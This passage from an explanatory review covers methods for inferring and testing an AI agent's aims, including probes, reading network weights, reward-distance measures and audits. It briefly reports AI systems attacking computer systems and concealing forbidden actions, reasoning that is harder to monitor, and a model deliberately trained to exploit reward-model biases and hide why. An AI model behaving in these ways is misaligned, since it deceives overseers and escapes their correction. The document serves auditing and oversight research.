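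The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason and trained probes to predict what was in each square. A probe with a hidden layer identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, identified 39.1% on a grid of the same size. The decoded maps were blurred. On average, they placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but they showed walls poorly.

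Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

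This is a sensible way to separate beliefs from aims, but the results need careful interpretation. The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, at about 87%, so the probe missed some of what the model had learned about the grid. An inaccurate decoded grid can also make a mistaken move look correct by chance, especially on an open grid, where two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal.

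The results also depend on when the network is probed. After the model had finished reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

Arghal and colleagues also ran the model on a second grid, with the agent or the goal moved, and copied activations between the two runs. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. Replacing activations at a single layer at the formatting tokens after the prompt, where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The map the probe decoded may therefore be a copy the model doesn't rely on, or one of several copies.

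The model's behaviour gave a clue to its aims that the probes did not. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A list of features with only the goal and the walls would have missed the key's influence.

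### Values that don't decide the action

In *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the probes predict how good each available action is. The study tests three open language models on two tasks. In one, the model must cross a five-by-five grid while seeing only the four neighbouring squares. In the other, it shops on a simulated website and receives a score from 0 to 1 for how well its purchase matches the instructions.

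For the grid, Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move by the length of the shortest remaining route on the map the model had seen, treating unseen squares as open. For shopping, they let the model continue 40 times after clicking each product and averaged the scores. They trained linear probes to use the model's activations to rank the actions, then compared the top-ranked action with the one the model chose.

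| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model's choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

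The models made many mistakes in the grid, but for nearly all of these mistakes the probe could still identify the best move from the activations. The models often moved back and forth between the same squares even when the activations contained enough information to choose a better move.

The models may not have evaluated the moves at all. Luo and colleagues could also decode the partial map almost perfectly, and on a grid this small, a probe trained on thousands of correct rankings might itself work out the best move from the map. They point out that the probe was right even where an obstacle forced a detour, so it wasn't just using the straight-line distance to the goal. But it may still have computed part of the ranking itself.

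Interventions help here. Luo and colleagues first changed the activations along the direction that the probe used to read the value. This had little effect on the model's choices. A second method, which they call natural value transport, worked more consistently, especially in later layers. It looks at how activations actually differ when values differ, for example between two observations that are identical except that one square is blocked. It fits a matrix B so that

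change in activations ≈ B × change in values

and then adds B times the desired change. Adding random changes of the same size, or using a B fitted to shuffled data, did not have the same consistent effect.

The direction for reading a value can differ from the direction for changing it. Suppose one activation equals the value plus some unrelated noise, and a second equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the value rises by 1, the activations change by (1, 0). Pushing them along (1, −1) also changes the second activation, which doesn't depend on the value, and later layers may respond unpredictably.

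Luo and colleagues then combined the two methods, using the probe to pick the better action and natural value transport to push the model towards it. Success on the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the largest. The test used only 100 maps, so the smaller gains could partly be luck. The controller also replaced any move into a known obstacle with the best valid one, which may account for some of the improvement. In the shopping task, the largest model's average score rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

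Even if a probe shows that an agent's activations rank actions exactly as its designers would, the agent may not follow that ranking when it chooses. In this study, the intended ranking was available in the activations at many of the decisions where the model chose a worse action.

### A signal that cameras would also provide

Robots offer a more extreme case, because many learn purely by imitation and never receive a reward. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, studied several policies trained this way, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They scored each moment of 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks. The score was zero throughout a failed attempt and rose towards 1 as a successful one neared its end. They then trained linear probes to predict the score from the policies' activations.

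On tasks the probes had not seen, the features of a policy called Pi0.5 explained 55% of the variation in the score, while elapsed progress explained 3%. To rule out shortcuts, the researchers compared moments from the same task and time step. A probe ranked the more promising moment higher in 94% of pairs, compared with 50% when they shuffled the labels.

However, general-purpose image networks that had never controlled a robot did almost as well, explaining 51%, and even a random projection explained 39%. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from what is visible in the picture, such as whether the plate is close to where it should be. A photograph would contain that information too, so finding a value-like signal in a network isn't evidence that the network has aims, or even that it controls anything.

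The signal was still useful for choosing actions. When a robot had to push a plate, Pi0.5 succeeded 26.7% of the time when run normally, 33.7% when one of 16 sampled continuations was picked at random, and 44.3% when the probe was used to help pick one. The gain was smaller on a task with a wine rack, and there was no clear gain on opening a drawer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy doesn't fully use the information in its activations. But the selection method first ran each continuation in a simulator, gave priority to any that completed the task there, and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. None of the main comparisons used the simulator without the probe, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the probe.

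### Reading network weights as text

All of these methods involve running the network. In 2026, researchers at MIT instead printed the weights of small networks as text and asked a language model, GPT-6 Astra, what the networks did. Two follow-up studies test the limits of this approach.

Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, used networks with 1,218 weights that play a repeated game. Both players choose one of two actions each round, and the network's choice depends on its opponent's past actions. Crayton gave the weights to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mid-sized open model, and asked it to predict the network's action after each of the fifteen possible opponent histories of up to three rounds. It got all fifteen right in 34 of 36 replies. In 62 of 66 replies it also recovered a complete set of rules that matched the network on every opponent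 sequence of up to ten rounds.

Repairing a network was much harder. Crayton changed one of a network's outputs, which altered two of its weights, and asked the model to find the first wrong move and repair the network. The model diagnosed 5 of 18 cases and repaired 4.

A complete table of actions still leaves the aim open. Suppose the table says that the network cooperates for as long as its opponent does, and suppose the opponent stops cooperating forever after a single betrayal. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, cooperating is at least as good as betraying whenever

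payoff for mutual cooperation ≥ 0.1 × payoff for betrayal + 0.9 × payoff for mutual betrayal

With payoffs of 1 for betrayal and 0.2 for mutual betrayal, the right-hand side is 0.28, so the network would act the same way whether cooperation was worth 0.3 or 0.6. An observer who recovered the table exactly would know the policy perfectly, but many rewards would still fit it, which is the problem inverse reinforcement learning starts with.

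Some of Crayton's networks had no reward to recover, because a program had translated a fixed set of rules directly into their weights or because they had learned to imitate such rules. The language model could correctly describe a rule like "copy the opponent's last move" even if the network was not trying to achieve anything.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the MIT experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and new networks. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained and named the Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. It also picked out the more sycophantic of two small language models from their weights in all six attempts. GPT-6 Astra had failed at this in all four of its attempts.

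Claude did worse on questions about training data. For language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, it answered "English" in all 15 runs. For policies trained on simple control tasks, it named a well-known benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs in 47 of 56 runs, although Kundu had padded the networks to hide their real shapes. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it recognises and otherwise answers with what is typical. This would be a serious problem in an audit, because the typical purpose of a network is usually the intended one.

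Claude also repaired policies. One edit raised the rate at which a simulated car reached its flag from 0% to 100%. But the repaired network followed a textbook controller, so Claude may have relied mainly on knowing how to solve the task.

An observer who only needs to know whether an agent will behave acceptably can sometimes check that without identifying its aim. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write small policy networks. He then used a program called a model checker to compute the probability that each network meets a requirement, such as reaching a goal without a collision. The checker covers every situation the policy can reach, so it doesn't depend on sampling. All 18 initial policies reached the best possible probability.

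The result holds only for the environment given to the checker. Gross's models wrote six policies for a transport task with two jobs, and only four of them also completed three jobs with certainty. Similarly, a checker with a model of ordinary CoinRun levels could confirm that an agent nearly always gets the coin, without revealing that the agent would run past a coin placed outside its usual place.

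### From full explanations to monitors

Frontier language models are far too large to check this way, and research teams have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change in Anthropic's team. That team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

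One reason to look inside the network is that models' written reasoning may become a less reliable sign of what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants better monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs some in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

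A monitor of this kind only has to detect signs of trouble in a particular run, not recover everything a model aims at. Developers can measure how often it misses known cases or raises false alarms. But it still has to distinguish a model that is acting on information from one that only contains it. A model that reads a report about a cyberattack will have activations related to cyberattacks, and so will a model that is planning one.

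## Testing inferred weights against new behaviour

Developers can score a monitor on cases where they know the answer, but nobody has a list of an agent's true weights to score inferred weights against. An observer can instead use the inferred weights to predict what the agent will do, then check the predictions. The observer can also compare the inferred reward with other rewards, train a new agent on it, ask people to judge it, or test the inference method on an agent deliberately given a known aim. Any of these tests can give a good result even when the inferred weights are wrong.

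### Choices the agent has not made yet

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal object and lost 0.1 on every other step. The twelve possible goals combined three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent in a second stage, one on each of the red and black goals. The two stages produced the 108 agents in their main analysis. Another 190 agents, trained with distractor objects that earned nothing, brought the total to 298.

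They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, across 100 runs. With an extra colour and two extra shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 pairs. The training reward didn't specify how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic.

For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed Boltzmann choice, meaning the agent picks A over B with probability σ(score of A − score of B). They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all the agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

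An agent can have coherent preferences that nobody intended. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though anyone who knew only about the second stage would have expected it to prefer red things and crosses. The accuracy figure shows that the scores describe these agents well whatever they prefer, so an observer still has to compare the scores with the intended preferences.

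Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and all features learn equally fast. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then worth 0.5, so later training on red crosses adds only 0.25 each to red and cross.

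| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on red diamonds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then trained on red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Trained only on red crosses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two-stage agent values diamonds more than crosses, although it trained on crosses last. The real agents showed the same three effects: old values persisted, repeated features gained value, and new features gained less value when they appeared with repeated ones. The fitted model also allows features to be learned at different speeds and to affect each other. Shapes generally mattered more than colours, with crosses strongest and black, the colour of the maze walls, weakest.

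| Training history used | Accuracy, counting runs that reached neither object | Accuracy, choice between the objects only |
|---|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| All stages, order ignored | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 71.69% |

The scores fitted to each agent's own choices also concern only the choice between objects, so 79.03% is probably the fairer figure to compare with 89.73%. An observer therefore still learns more from watching an agent than from knowing its training history. But the history helps in deciding which rivals to test, because a feature from an early stage of training is easy to overlook. These results come from one kind of network and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

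The held-out pairs were also a fairly easy test, because they were a random quarter of all the pairs and the observer had usually seen the agent choose between each object and many others. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a way to pick harder tests in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. They call a maze distinguishing if a mouse that does as well as possible at reaching the corner may do badly at getting the cheese. They prove that if distinguishing mazes make up at most a share ε of training, and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse can always head for the corner and still come within ε of the best average return.

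If the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 test mazes, an observer who wrongly thinks a corner-seeking mouse wants cheese will still predict its destination correctly 99% of the time. The observer should therefore report accuracy separately for the mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward's values from another's is a poor way to tell how far an inferred reward is from the intended one, or whether two methods of inference agree. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that doubling a reward changes the numbers without changing which policies are better, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

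Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that ignores scale and potential shaping. It first standardises each reward:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

Here M(s) is the average reward for moving from s to a randomly drawn situation with a randomly drawn action, and M̄ is the average of M over all situations. We can see the effect on the earlier shaped reward that seemed to penalise driving away from crates. We assume the floor has four equally likely squares, one with a crate, and that there is no discounting.

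| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear square to clear square | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Clear square to crate | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| Crate to clear square | −1 | −5 | 1 |

The two rewards are identical once standardised, although they appear to value crates in opposite ways. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

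In one example, Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a three-by-three grid. Both lead to the same route when every move goes as planned. If the agent might slip, one of them makes it worth taking a detour, with a penalty of 1, to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. Watching an agent that never slips would not reveal the difference, but the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27.

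The result depends on which moves the observer includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show this. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where its value is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was almost 0 on moves from an expert, who never goes there, but 0.40 on moves from a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

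STARC also ignores shifts of reward between the chance outcomes of a move. It replaces each reward with the average, over the next situations, of

R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

where V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as moving at random. It then rescales the result and measures the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove that it limits, from above and below, how much an agent could lose in the worst case by following one reward instead of the other. In 49,152 comparisons on small random worlds, one version had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

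STARC gets this precision by using the rules of movement, so a distance of zero on a dry floor may not hold on a slippery one, and the observer should recompute it with the new rules. Estimates from samples can also be rough. For a simulated robot arm, STARC put a reward equivalent to the true one at a distance of 0.90 instead of 0. It put the opposite reward at 1.71, which kept the two in the right order despite the inaccurate distances.

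Some comparisons have weaker requirements. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses measures that range from weak, where two rewards only have to imply the same best action, to strong, where the whole reward has to match. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how two rewards rank a varied set of runs, partly because training a policy in its environments is resource-intensive.

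When the reward is a neural network, changes in its output under altered situations are hard to interpret. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) show why in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a network to predict the reward in a grid where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. Covering the block hides it, and the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if not. When they deleted the block, the network output nearly 1, even though the agent had not reached the goal.

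The researchers then tried a grid with two goal blocks, so that one was always visible. The network now gave about 0 on arrival and slightly negative values otherwise, very unlike the true reward. But agents trained on its output did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward, because arriving was still the best thing to do. A tiny change to the reward, however, could send an agent to the wrong place if it swapped the best and second-best situations. Michaud and colleagues also describe a grid where this network would fail badly, in which touching some object removes all the goal blocks. An agent trained on the network's output would go for that object.

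All these distances need a second reward to compare with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain the true rewards. In an audit, the observer can write down the intended reward and measure how far the inferred one is from it, but a small distance is reassuring only if the inferred reward describes the agent accurately. Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of rewards from different methods, since agreement makes an answer more likely to be right. This helps less if the methods share a mistake, such as a missing feature.

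### Training a new agent on the inferred reward

Another way to test an inferred reward is to train a new agent on it and see whether it behaves like the original. This can catch flawed rewards that look fine on recorded data, as it did with the language model that learned to write fragments to avoid toxic words.

Gleave and colleagues ran this test in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall. They learned rewards in several ways, trained new agents on them, and measured the agents' returns under the true reward. They also trained agents in a second maze with the wall in a different position.

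| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons of runs | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, situations only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, situations and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

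The imitators that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards had done well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The rewards seem to have been sensible only for the moves those imitators made. A new agent starts by making different moves, and the rewards misled it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found similar failures with rewards learned from preferences in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). The severity of these failures could depend on the reward model's design and the runs it had learned from.

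A failure doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because the new agent may have trained badly. The result can also depend on the amount of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that its repaired rewards mostly still worked with new random seeds and longer training, but recommends training for as many steps as the repair process used.

Success in the same environment is also weak evidence. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A above C and C above B. Both lead the agent to A, but if the way to A is blocked, the learned reward leads it to C, the user's last choice. Similarly, only a test on the clear floor could distinguish a warehouse robot rewarded for driving from one that avoids crates.

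An agent trained on the inferred reward can match the original agent on new levels even when the inference is wrong, if both trained on the same old levels. Suppose an observer wrongly concludes that a CoinRun agent aims at the coin, and trains a second agent to get coins on ordinary levels. The second agent will probably learn to run to the end of the level too. Both agents will then run past a moved coin, and the observer will think the inference has passed the test. To avoid this, the observer should train the second agent on levels with coins in many places, so that it learns to pursue the coin itself. If it then goes for moved coins and the original agent doesn't, the inference is wrong.

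The new agent may also be more capable than the old one in the new situations, even if both have the same aim. In the experiment with the moved wall, agents trained in the original maze ran straight into the wall. If a newly trained agent went around it, that would not show that the old agents had a different aim.

### Asking people whether the reward makes sense

People can sometimes spot a bad reward from an explanation of it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a method in which a tester picks a recorded situation and asks for an explanation, which gives the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. Suppose a car has learned to stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs. If the explanation gives dogs no weight, the tester can predict that the car won't stop for a dog walking alone, even though no recording shows this.

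If the explanation fails the test, the tester sees another explanation that also fits the recordings and says which is better. The method then rules out rewards that conflict with this answer. If the explanations were random, each comparison would remove half of the remaining rewards on average, so seven comparisons would remove about 99% of them.

Mahmud and colleagues tried this in five simulated worlds where features that occurred together in the recordings did not in the tests. In WaterWorld, for example, water was always in the same places during training, so a penalty on those places fitted the recordings as well as a penalty on water. The table gives the average reward in the test layouts.

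| World | No explanations | Signed explanations | Explanations without signs | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dogs and pedestrians | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Road navigation | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coins and enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Adding more recordings eventually stopped helping because they came from the same source and didn't separate the features, whereas the explanations did. In WaterWorld and the coin world, the tester only had to work out which features mattered, and unsigned explanations did as well or nearly as well as signed ones. Unsigned explanations did much worse with lava and with dogs, where the tester also needed to know whether a feature counted for or against. With dogs and pedestrians, they did even worse than no explanations.

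These experiments assume a tester who reliably recognises the right explanation, and Mahmud and colleagues report no study with human testers. The second half of the method moves the inferred reward towards what the tester wants, which is useful for training a new car but would hide an unintended aim in an existing one. An auditor should therefore use only the first half, and treat a failed explanation as a finding to investigate.

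In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert show pairs of short runs instead of weights. Both runs start in the same situation and then differ, and each is shown with its average reward. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer might guess that the reward discourages swerving. A search algorithm looks for informative pairs, such as similar runs with very different rewards.

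Wehner and colleagues used adversarial IRL to learn a reward for rescuing people from a burning building, then generated 800 such pairs to explain it. Their "viewer" was a small neural network given 46 hand-made features of each run. It learned to predict rewards for new runs much better from the selected pairs than from random ones, but its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. Much of the reward therefore remained unexplained, even with hundreds of examples. A person would see far fewer examples but might draw better conclusions from each one, and the researchers call for a study to test this.

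### Planting an aim for auditors to find

Researchers can test an auditing method on an agent whose aim they already know. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such test. One team invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and not to admit why it behaved this way.

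The researchers used the other five biases to check whether the planting had worked. A model with 47 separate habits would have had no reason to exploit them. This model exploited them, along with further biases that the researchers introduced during testing. Its behaviour therefore fits the single aim of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly.

Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team had no access to the data. Each team first explored freely, then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

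The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The successful teams found the few training documents about reward-model biases, which were enough to give them the whole list of biases. One researcher on the fastest team found these documents in 90 minutes by using a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active when the model read a phrase about an AI with worrying behaviours. But an ordinary search of the training data for the same phrase worked equally well.

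The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from an odd recipe. Searching for the recipe found only more recipes, but some of the model's active features were about reward-model biases. Turning these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

Someone who fitted weights to this model's replies might have found a positive weight on chocolate in recipes and on dozens of other odd features. Even if each weight had been correct, the list would not have shown what those features had in common or predicted how the model would respond to a newly described bias.

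Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. A real audit may have no small set of documents that explains everything. A planted aim also tests only whether auditors can find aims of that kind, and an aim that arose by accident might leave different traces.

### A protocol for an obstacle-avoiding robot

Suppose an observer has watched the warehouse robot on the original floor, where the short route takes 4 steps and hits a crate and the detour takes 6 steps. The robot takes the detour 88% of the time, and the observer infers weights of −1 per step and −4 per collision. At least three other explanations fit this behaviour. The robot might be rewarded for driving and indifferent to crates. It might favour the right-hand side, where the detour is. Or it might fail to notice one crate in ten and have a collision weight of about −5.3.

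Before testing, the observer should write down what each explanation predicts and check that the robot can drive every new route when nothing is in the way. The observer should then change one thing at a time. The table shows how often the robot should take the detour.

| Floor | Inferred weights | Rewarded for driving | Favours the right | Misses one crate in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
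| Mirrored, so the detour is on the left | 88% | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Detour of 10 steps | 12% | 99.8% | 88% | 31% |
| Crate brightly lit | 88% | 88% | 88% | 97% |

With 200 runs on each floor, chance would rarely move a rate of 88% by more than about 5 percentage points, so most of these differences would be obvious.

If the detour rate falls to around 12% on the mirrored floor, the robot was following a side of the room, which refutes the collision weight. The observer should also move the crate onto the detour. The inferred weights predict that the robot will then take the detour only 0.2% of the time, so a robot that still takes it often isn't avoiding crates.

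As the detour gets longer, the detour rate should fall to 50% at 8 steps, 12% at 10 and 2% at 12. If it rises, the step weight has the wrong sign. If it hardly changes, the robot may be following a habit or treating collisions as forbidden, and a collision penalty of 4 won't describe its behaviour. If it falls faster or slower than predicted, the sizes of the weights are wrong or the robot doesn't always see the crate. For example, a rate of 31% at 10 steps fits the robot that misses one crate in ten, but it also fits a robot that always sees the crate and has weights of −0.7 and −3.4.

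Lighting the crate separates those two robots, because the detour rate should rise to 97% for the one with poor sight and stay at 88% for the other. Any clear rise refutes the assumption that the robot already saw every crate, and so also the weight of −4 that depended on it. The observer should also light the short route when it is empty. The detour rate should stay at 12% there, and if it changes, the robot is reacting to the light. If the robot still avoids a crate that its camera can't see, it is relying on something else, such as a memory of where crates usually stand.

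Both routes have always ended at the loading bay, so none of these tests can measure the arrival weight. Suppose that weight is meant to be 10. The observer can move the bay to a place 6 clear steps away, leave its old site empty 4 clear steps away, and end the run when the robot reaches either one. The returns are 4 for the bay and −4 for the old site, so the robot should almost always choose the bay. If it goes to the old site, it has learned to go to that location rather than to the bay, like the agents that ran past the coin.

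The bay's position could also affect how the robot treats crates, as food did for the agents that evolved to approach pitfalls. To check, the observer can give the robot two equally long routes to the bay, one of which passes close to a crate without touching it, and run the test with the crate near the bay and again with it far away. Under the inferred weights, the robot should choose each route equally often in both cases. If it prefers the route near the crate in both, the list needs a feature for being near crates. If it prefers that route only when the crate is near the bay, it may be using crates as a sign that the bay is close.

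If a test fails, the observer will probably want to adjust the weights or add a feature. The new reading is then based partly on the failed floor, so it needs to be tested with new predictions on floors the observer hasn't used yet.
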